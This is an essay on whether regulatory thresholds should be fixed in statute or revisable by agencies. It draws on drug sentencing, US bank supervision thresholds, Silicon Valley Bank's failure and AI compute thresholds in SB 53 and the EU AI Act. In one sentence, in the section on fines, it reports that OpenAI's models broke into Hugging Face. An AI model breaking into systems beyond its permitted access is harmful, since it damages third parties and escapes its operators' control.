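| Penalty trigger | Drug weights for mandatory minimum sentences | Drug quantities in the Sentencing Guidelines |

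The chip export limits are revisable but fall between a filter and a penalty. The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold would be partly fixed, because an official could raise it but not lower it.

The EU threshold and the drug minimums differ on both of the table's dimensions, so the 24 years that the 100-to-1 crack ratio lasted are a poor guide to the EU Act. It is more useful to compare the drug minimums with the Sentencing Guidelines, since both set penalties but only the minimums are fixed. In 1993 the Sentencing Commission stopped counting most of the weight of the paper in LSD cases, but Congress has never made that change to the minimums.

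The remaining comparison needs a fixed threshold that has been in use for many years. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, but US bank supervision has an older example.

### The $50 billion bank threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to supervise bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, more strictly once they had $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold enough assets that they could sell quickly, plan for their own orderly failure and undergo stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. The threshold was a filter because companies could legally grow past it.

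Size was a proxy for systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure would spread to others. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains that many economists worry more about a bank's complexity and its ties to other firms. Size is only roughly related to these but is much easier to measure. In mid-2017 the covered companies ranged from CIT Group, with $50 billion in assets, to JPMorgan Chase, with more than fifty times as much, and there was no natural gap in size at which to set the threshold.

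Some members of Congress thought the threshold covered too many harmless banks. It also did not cover some large firms, including a bank above $50 billion that had no holding company. A council of regulators could designate important nonbank firms individually, much as the European Commission can designate AI models. By the end of 2017 it had designated four, but a court had overturned one designation and the council had withdrawn two others.

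*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018) counts the banks up to 20 per cent below and above each threshold to see whether banks avoided the thresholds. The table gives the average number of banks just below a threshold for each bank just above it.

| Assets | Rules that began there under Dodd-Frank | Before the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
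| $10 billion | Stress tests run by the bank itself, and a cap on debit card fees | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| $25 billion | None | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion | Most of the stricter rules | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio did not change at $25 billion, which suggests that the rules caused the bunching elsewhere. The evidence is stronger at $10 billion, where about 31 banks were close to the line in 2015–2017, than at $50 billion, where about five were. Hou and Warusawitharana also cite a study that found banks had not deliberately stayed under $10 billion to escape the cap on card fees.

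In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, lets the Fed apply any of the stricter rules to companies with at least $100 billion. It also requires the Fed to avoid sharp jumps in requirements where possible. The Fed responded in 2019 by setting new thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

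*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) found that banks' behaviour changed again. Bunching below $50 billion declined, and banks grew past that size about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The new thresholds did not stop growth, since five banks passed $100 billion and four passed $250 billion after the change.

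The study cites an estimate that Dodd-Frank's rules cost a bank with just over $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year. Only about $1 million of that, or 0.002 per cent of the bank's assets, came from the $50 billion threshold. The estimate was inferred from the bunching, so it reflects how much banks would give up to avoid the rules, not what they spend on lawyers and staff. Even so, it suggests that a filter with modest costs and no penalty for crossing can change what firms do near the line.

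### Silicon Valley Bank

California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. The bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures*, far above the old threshold but below the new one. When it and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, regulators feared a general run and guaranteed even the banks' uninsured deposits. Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size posed less systemic risk.

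The Federal Reserve later worked out which rules the bank would have faced if Congress and the Fed had left the earlier ones alone.

| Requirement | Rules in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Stress tests run by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Liquid assets, as a share of expected withdrawals in a 30-day crisis | No minimum yet | 100% (the bank would have had 91% in December 2022) |
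| Falls in the value of bonds available for sale | The bank could leave them out of its capital | Counted, cutting its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% |

The $50 billion threshold would not have triggered all of these requirements. The full liquidity minimum and the stricter treatment of bonds applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank had crossed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020. The Fed also notes that the bank might have kept its assets or foreign business smaller if the old rules had still applied.

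The old rules probably would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. It lost money on bonds because interest rates rose, but the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed very low rates. The liquidity rule also treated US government bonds as safe even after their price had fallen. Russo (2023), the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, calculated that the bank would have needed twice the required liquid assets to withstand withdrawals of $142 billion over two days. By the Fed's figures, the bank was about $14 billion short of the old minimum in February 2023, so closing that gap would have covered only about a tenth of those withdrawals.

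Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented it, but told the Senate that they would still have left the bank stronger (Barr, 2023). That seems fair, since earlier stress tests and public liquidity figures would have given the managers and the Fed more reason to act. But a threshold can cover the right bank and still achieve little if the regulator does not follow through. The Federal Reserve (2023) also blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who had not made the bank fix the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

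The failure is also a poor argument against fixed thresholds in particular. Congress raised the threshold too far for this bank, but the Fed had the power to correct the error and did not. The 2018 law let the Fed apply the full set of stricter rules to banks from $100 billion, a size this bank passed in 2021. The Richmond Fed reported that in August 2018 a group of senators urged the Fed to use its new discretion to loosen rules for large banks that posed no systemic risk. The Fed chose lighter requirements for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion and gave them a long time to comply.

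### What AI fines can deter

An AI law could deter developers from breaching the duties that apply above its threshold, from causing harm, or from crossing the threshold at all. Fines most directly deter breaches of those duties.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

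The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind revenue when a company is growing fast. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter for a year, 3 per cent of that year's turnover would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A fine in 2026 would instead be based on turnover in 2025, when Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter. A full year at that rate would be $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million, less than one day's revenue at the 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter.

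Becker's model gives a way to compare these figures. Suppose a duty costs $5 million a year to meet. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of a fine multiplied by the amount of the fine is more than $5 million.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to make compliance cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU, on turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | 3% |
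| EU, on turnover of $68 billion | $2.04 billion | 0.25% |

California's fines would exceed the saving only if the state proved more than five violations a year and won the maximum fine for each. That could happen if a company neglected several duties or failed to report several incidents. The EU figures are also maximums, which a regulator is unlikely to impose for a first failure to file a document.

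Companies also have reasons to comply besides fines. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would cost far more than most fines. A company that breaks its published safety framework may lose customers, and California's suit against OpenAI shows that a misleading statement about safety can lead to a case under general law. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for stricter laws than SB 53, so their compliance would be weak evidence of the $1 million fine's effect. The behavior of a rich developer that opposed the law would be better evidence.

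SB 53's fine adds even less to the reasons a developer already has to avoid causing harm. The law counts damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe, and another $1 million hardly matters to a developer facing a claim that large. The fine also provides little marginal deterrence, because the maximum is the same for hiding a minor incident as for hiding one that nearly killed people, though a judge can impose less for the minor one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, but that is not enough to judge the law by, since nobody knows how many such incidents there would have been without it.

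### How a regulator could find undeclared compute

The regulator must also know that the law applies to a developer before it can impose a fine. Banks report their assets every quarter under common accounting rules, while AI developers count their own training compute by varying methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests using the records of cloud companies, which already bill customers by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour).

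These records work well for clearing small developers. An Nvidia H100 at its full rated speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take at least 28 million chip-hours. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which lowers the minimum to 14 million. A regulator can therefore tell from these records alone that a company that rented 10 million chip-hours in total cannot have trained a model above the state threshold on H100s.

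For the largest developers, the same calculation is nearly useless. A company with 250,000 H100s uses 28 million chip-hours in less than five days. It could have spent them training one large model, running hundreds of experiments or answering customers' questions. Only its internal records would show which, and if it owns its data centres, there is no cloud company to ask.

Outside auditors could examine those records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute, along with its training processes and the minutes of its decisions. They define four levels of audit, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that most outside assessments still relied on public information and that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so an audit today depends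 partly on the company's honesty.

Other measures could also make cheating riskier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to monitor training runs below the threshold, so that regulators notice when a developer splits up its work or moves it to another firm. Some researchers also want chips that can record or prove how much computing they have done. Protecting whistleblowers may be more useful in the short run, because a large training run involves many people and most of them know roughly how big it is.

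No public evidence shows that any developer has kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 operations because of a law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such avoidance only as a possibility. Anthropic credits better algorithms for the Claude models below 10^26 and wants a lower threshold, so those models are not an example of avoidance.

This absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal bunching like that of the banks, and developers could often avoid the threshold easily. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6 per cent and lose almost no capability. The public would lose little from the smaller model, but the regulator might no longer receive reports on one of the strongest models in the world. Only developers planning to go well above the threshold would have to give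 up much capability to stay below it.

The incentive to stay below the threshold also varies between developers. Under SB 53, a company that has already trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so keeping its next model below avoids only the duties tied to that model. A rich company whose models have all been smaller can avoid every duty by staying below. If any companies limit compute to avoid duties, they are most likely to be of this second kind.

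### The case for letting an agency change the threshold

An agency can usually correct a threshold sooner than a legislature can. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.2 × 10^25 in thirteen months. Thirteen months is roughly the soonest an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 could take effect. During the EU's normal three-month period for objections to a delegated act, the figure would fall only to about 7.7 × 10^25, though the Commission would also need time to draft the change.

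Commenting on California's expert report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because they expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete. Brundage and colleagues also want any threshold for mandatory audits to be revisable.

Some thresholds can be revised automatically. Hou and Warusawitharana suggest linking bank thresholds to inflation, as the US tax system does with income brackets. Rising prices nearly always bring more people and firms above a fixed dollar threshold. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that has not changed since 1972 and would now be more than $75,000 if adjusted for inflation. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of such thresholds, argues that the many minor reports that result can hide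 real money laundering.

Compute thresholds have no equivalent of a price index, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and there is no agreed way to combine the two. Someone therefore has to judge where to set it, and a specialised agency can do that more often than a legislature can.

### The case against

The first drawback of a revisable threshold is uncertainty for developers. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26, and halfway through, an agency lowers the threshold to 10^25. If the law requires developers to protect a model from theft throughout training, this developer has already missed months of required protection. An agency could avoid the problem by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin after a notice period, but the change would then take longer to reach the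 models that prompted it.

Arnold and Bernardo also discuss the fear that an agency will extend a law to firms the legislature never meant to regulate. They propose writing limits into the law. For example, it could allow an agency to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially raise a named risk. Officials could then lower the threshold when small models became dangerous, but they couldn't use a law on catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering the threshold also prevents that kind of overreach, but it stops officials from lowering the threshold to cover dangerous small models.

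Revisable thresholds attract lobbying, but legislatures are open to the same pressure, so fixing a threshold in statute mainly changes when firms lobby and whom they approach. In June 2026 two banking associations told the Fed that raising its thresholds was "urgently necessary", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics reports that the $10 billion threshold for the cap on debit card fees began at $1 billion, and that lawmakers apparently raised it to get the measure passed.

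How soon a threshold is revised also depends on whom its errors harm. Banks waited eight years for Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, while people sentenced for crack waited 24 years for a change to the sentencing ratio. Banks have lobbyists and can show what the rules cost them. Companies that an AI threshold covers needlessly will know it and complain, but the future victims of a model it misses do not know who they are. Most of the pressure on an agency will therefore probably be to raise the threshold, although Anthropic has asked for a lower one.

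An agency may also do nothing with its power. According to the U.S. Code (2017), the Fed could raise the $50 billion threshold for some of the stricter rules if the council of regulators recommended it. In May 2018 most of those rules still began at $50 billion. The European Commission has not changed its 10^25 threshold or, as far as the public knows, designated any models. Leaving a threshold alone can be the right decision, but unless the agency has to explain itself, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose to do so or neglected the matter.

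Review deadlines help agencies keep thresholds up to date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which every US federal agency that replied said periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as every three years. AI thresholds would need much more frequent reviews, and the agency would need staff who understand how companies train models.

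Revisable thresholds are easy to abolish mainly when they are set by executive order, as in the 2023 order that President Trump revoked. The European Commission can change the number in the AI Act but cannot repeal the duties it triggers. It could in theory raise the number so high that no model reached it, but the Act ties any change to the state of the art, and someone could challenge such a change in court. The US chip rules have no such requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed them in January 2026 without asking for comments.

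### Why legislatures usually fix criminal penalties

The case for fixed thresholds is stronger when crossing one can send someone to prison. People should be able to find out beforehand what the law forbids and how severe the punishment is, a principle lawyers call fair notice. The US Constitution also forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Under a second principle, the separation of powers, elected legislators should decide what counts as a crime and how long the sentence can be, because officials who both defined crimes and prosecuted them would have too much power.

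These principles still allow some delegation. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), a man convicted of selling cocaine argued that Congress had unlawfully given its own power to the Sentencing Commission. The Supreme Court rejected his argument by eight votes to one. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that Congress had given the Commission goals, listed factors for it to consider and required its sentencing ranges to stay within statutory limits. The Commission could decide how severely to punish a crime within those limits, but it could not create crimes. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented because the Commission's only job was to make rules with the force of law, which he thought Congress had to do itself.

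*Touby v. United States* (1991) went further, because it concerned the power to decide what was a crime. Congress had let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug if this was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The defendants, who were convicted of making a stimulant banned in this way, argued that Congress had to give more specific instructions when it let an official define a crime. The Court did not decide whether they were right, because it found the instructions specific enough even if they were. The Attorney General had to consider the drug's pattern of abuse and its risk to public health, and to publish a notice 30 days ahead. The ban expired after a year unless he extended it by six months.

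The Bureau of Industry and Security can change the chip export limits by regulation, and someone who wilfully exports a restricted chip without a licence can go to prison. Congress defined the crime and set the maximum sentence, and the agency decides which chips are restricted.

Under these rulings, Congress could probably let the Sentencing Commission change the drug weights that trigger mandatory minimums, if it set clear limits, but it has chosen to keep that power. Fair notice is a good reason to stop an agency from lowering a weight overnight, since a person could then face ten years for an amount that had carried five. That concern does not apply to raising a weight, because nobody is unfairly surprised by a shorter sentence. The argument for leaving such increases to Congress therefore has to rest on democratic control, which Congress exercised in 1995 when it rejected the Commission's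 plan to treat crack and powder cocaine equally.

The main duties in the AI laws carry civil fines, so a developer that misjudges a new threshold does not risk prison. A notice period addresses most of the unfairness of raising or lowering the threshold. If lawmakers later add criminal penalties, they would have more reason to fix the threshold in statute, or at least to follow *Touby* and make any extension by an agency temporary until the legislature confirms it.
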